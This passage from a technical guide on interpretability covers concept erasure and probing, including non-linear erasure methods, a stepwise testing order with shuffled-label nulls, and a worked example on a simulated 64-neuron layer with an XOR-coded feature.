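Both classes now have mean 0 and variance 0.56, so quadratic probes can't beat a constant guess on cross-entropy. Before the erasure, the best possible classifier was 87.5% accurate, because both classes could take the values ±1. Now the classes share no values, so a classifier that checks the exact value is always right. Quirke and Belrose explain their image results similarly, saying that pixel values lie within a box and the separate maps turn it into a differently shaped box for each class.

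The table adds two networks and two kinds of edit to the earlier results for normalised CIFAR-10 images. As before, higher numbers mean harder to learn.

| Network | Unedited | Equal means | Equal means and covariances, separate maps | Reduced covariance differences, one map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |
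| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |

Equalising the means made the images harder to learn for every network. With separate maps, the two modern networks, Swin and ConvNeXt, at first learned more slowly than with any other edit. After about 16 epochs their loss dropped sharply and ended up below that of networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. It also happened in all their two- and three-layer feedforward networks on another image set, CIFARNet, so using a simple probe doesn't prevent it.

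If a non-linear probe succeeds after this kind of erasure, it may have found a higher-order code or an artifact left by the eraser. It is safer to leave the activations unchanged and test whether a non-linear probe beats a quadratic one on held-out data. Erasing with a single map, fitted on other data and applied to all examples, is also safe.

Density-matching methods use such a map and try to equalise the classes' whole distributions. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between classes, which compares the similarity of examples within a class with that of examples from different classes. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Their method worked poorly when the class means differed strongly, so it did better when those differences were removed first.

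On a set of short biographies, this two-step version cut a non-linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. But it kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Density matching also targets differences of every order at once, so it can't show which order carried the feature.

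Methods that use non-linear maps have had mixed success. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that the best earlier methods left the erased attribute predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance in the main comparisons. Their method brought this close to chance, but lost more of the other information when the erased attribute was strongly correlated with the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives guarantees for an encoder that is independent of the label and preserves the other information, but training has to achieve that independence.

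The conditional leakage described earlier can occur even after perfect erasure. He and colleagues prove that it must occur whenever the erased activations still carry information about a second, correlated label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also found that low overall leakage to linear probes doesn't guarantee low leakage within groups. Researchers should therefore repeat any erasure test within each group.

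### An order of testing

Researchers should run the tests from simple to complex, because a simple code can make the complex tests succeed too. Before starting, they should fix the layer and the data, use equal numbers of examples from each class, match the classes on length and position, and set aside test data, keeping groups such as paraphrases entirely in either the training or the test set.

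| Step | Test | Null | If the result beats the null | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any information | Small non-linear network | Shuffled labels, and a probe given only the confounds | The layer carries readable information | Stop at "nothing found with this sample" |
| 2. Means | Distance between class means | Shuffled labels | There is a mean code | No difference in means found |
| 3. Beyond linear | Network against linear probe, same test examples | Equal accuracy | There is also something non-linear | Stop at the result of step 2 |
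| 4. Covariances | Extreme eigenvalues, then a held-out score along their eigenvectors | Labels shuffled after centring each class | There is a second-order code | Go to step 6 |
| 5. Second feature | Slice test and angle | Labels shuffled within slices | XOR code if perpendicular, magnitude code if parallel | "Second-order, axes not identified" |
| 6. Beyond quadratic | Network against quadratic probe, same test examples | Equal accuracy | Something is left to explain | The second-order description is enough for now |

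None of these steps shows that the network uses the code, which takes edits like those in the country puzzle.

The right conclusion is "non-linear, form unknown" when the network reliably beats the quadratic probe in step 6 and plots of the activations show no separate clusters that would explain it. The same conclusion applies when step 3 finds something non-linear but steps 4 and 6 find nothing, because there could be many covariance differences, each too small to distinguish from noise. A researcher who keeps trying second features until one passes the slice test will probably find one by accident. With 20 irrelevant candidates and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

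Testing many layers raises the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that with B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles can be enough for a single test at the 5% level. Dividing that 5% equally among 32 layers requires at least 639 shuffles. The paper also recommends running the same comparison on a copy of the network with random weights, which shows how much a probe can read from an untrained network.

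### The procedure on a simulated layer

The values below are for a layer of 64 neurons, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A signal adds +1 or −1 along each of two perpendicular directions, and an example belongs to class 1 if the two signs differ. This is layout C with a lot of noise. There are 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples per class, and a second label gives the sign along the second direction. All the values are calculated, some with large-sample approximations, rather than simulated.

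| Quantity | Expected if the labels meant nothing | Expected here |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Held-out AUROC of a linear probe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Extreme eigenvalues of the covariance difference | about ±0.75 | about ±2.1 |
| Held-out AUROC of the squares along those two eigenvectors | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Held-out AUROC after multiplying by the second label | 0.50 | 0.92 |

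In step 1, even the best possible classifier would be only 73.3% accurate, because the noise often flips a sign. A trained network would do somewhat worse, but with 2,000 test examples, accuracy above about 52% would be unlikely to arise by chance. There is no difference in means in step 2, and the network is more accurate than the linear probe in step 3. In step 4, two eigenvalues with opposite signs lie well outside the range for shuffled labels. The difference between the squared projections onto their eigenvectors scores nearly 0.82, which is what it would score if the directions were known exactly.

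A full quadratic probe would be a poor choice for step 4, since its 2,145 weights outnumber the 2,000 training examples. Principal components would work here because the two signal directions have a variance of 2 and the others a variance of 1. If ten unrelated directions had a variance of 9, the first eight components would leave out the signal directions, and a quadratic probe on them would score about 0.5.

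Step 5 identifies the XOR code because the class direction within a slice is about 90 degrees from the direction of the second label. Without that label, the procedure would stop at "second-order, axes not identified". The network adds nothing in step 6, because checking whether the two signs agree is already the best possible rule.

With only 100 training examples per class, meaningless labels would give eigenvalues up to about ±2.5, and the real labels would give eigenvalues around ±3. The same code would then barely stand out from noise, and failing to find it in step 4 would be weak evidence about how the layer stores the feature.
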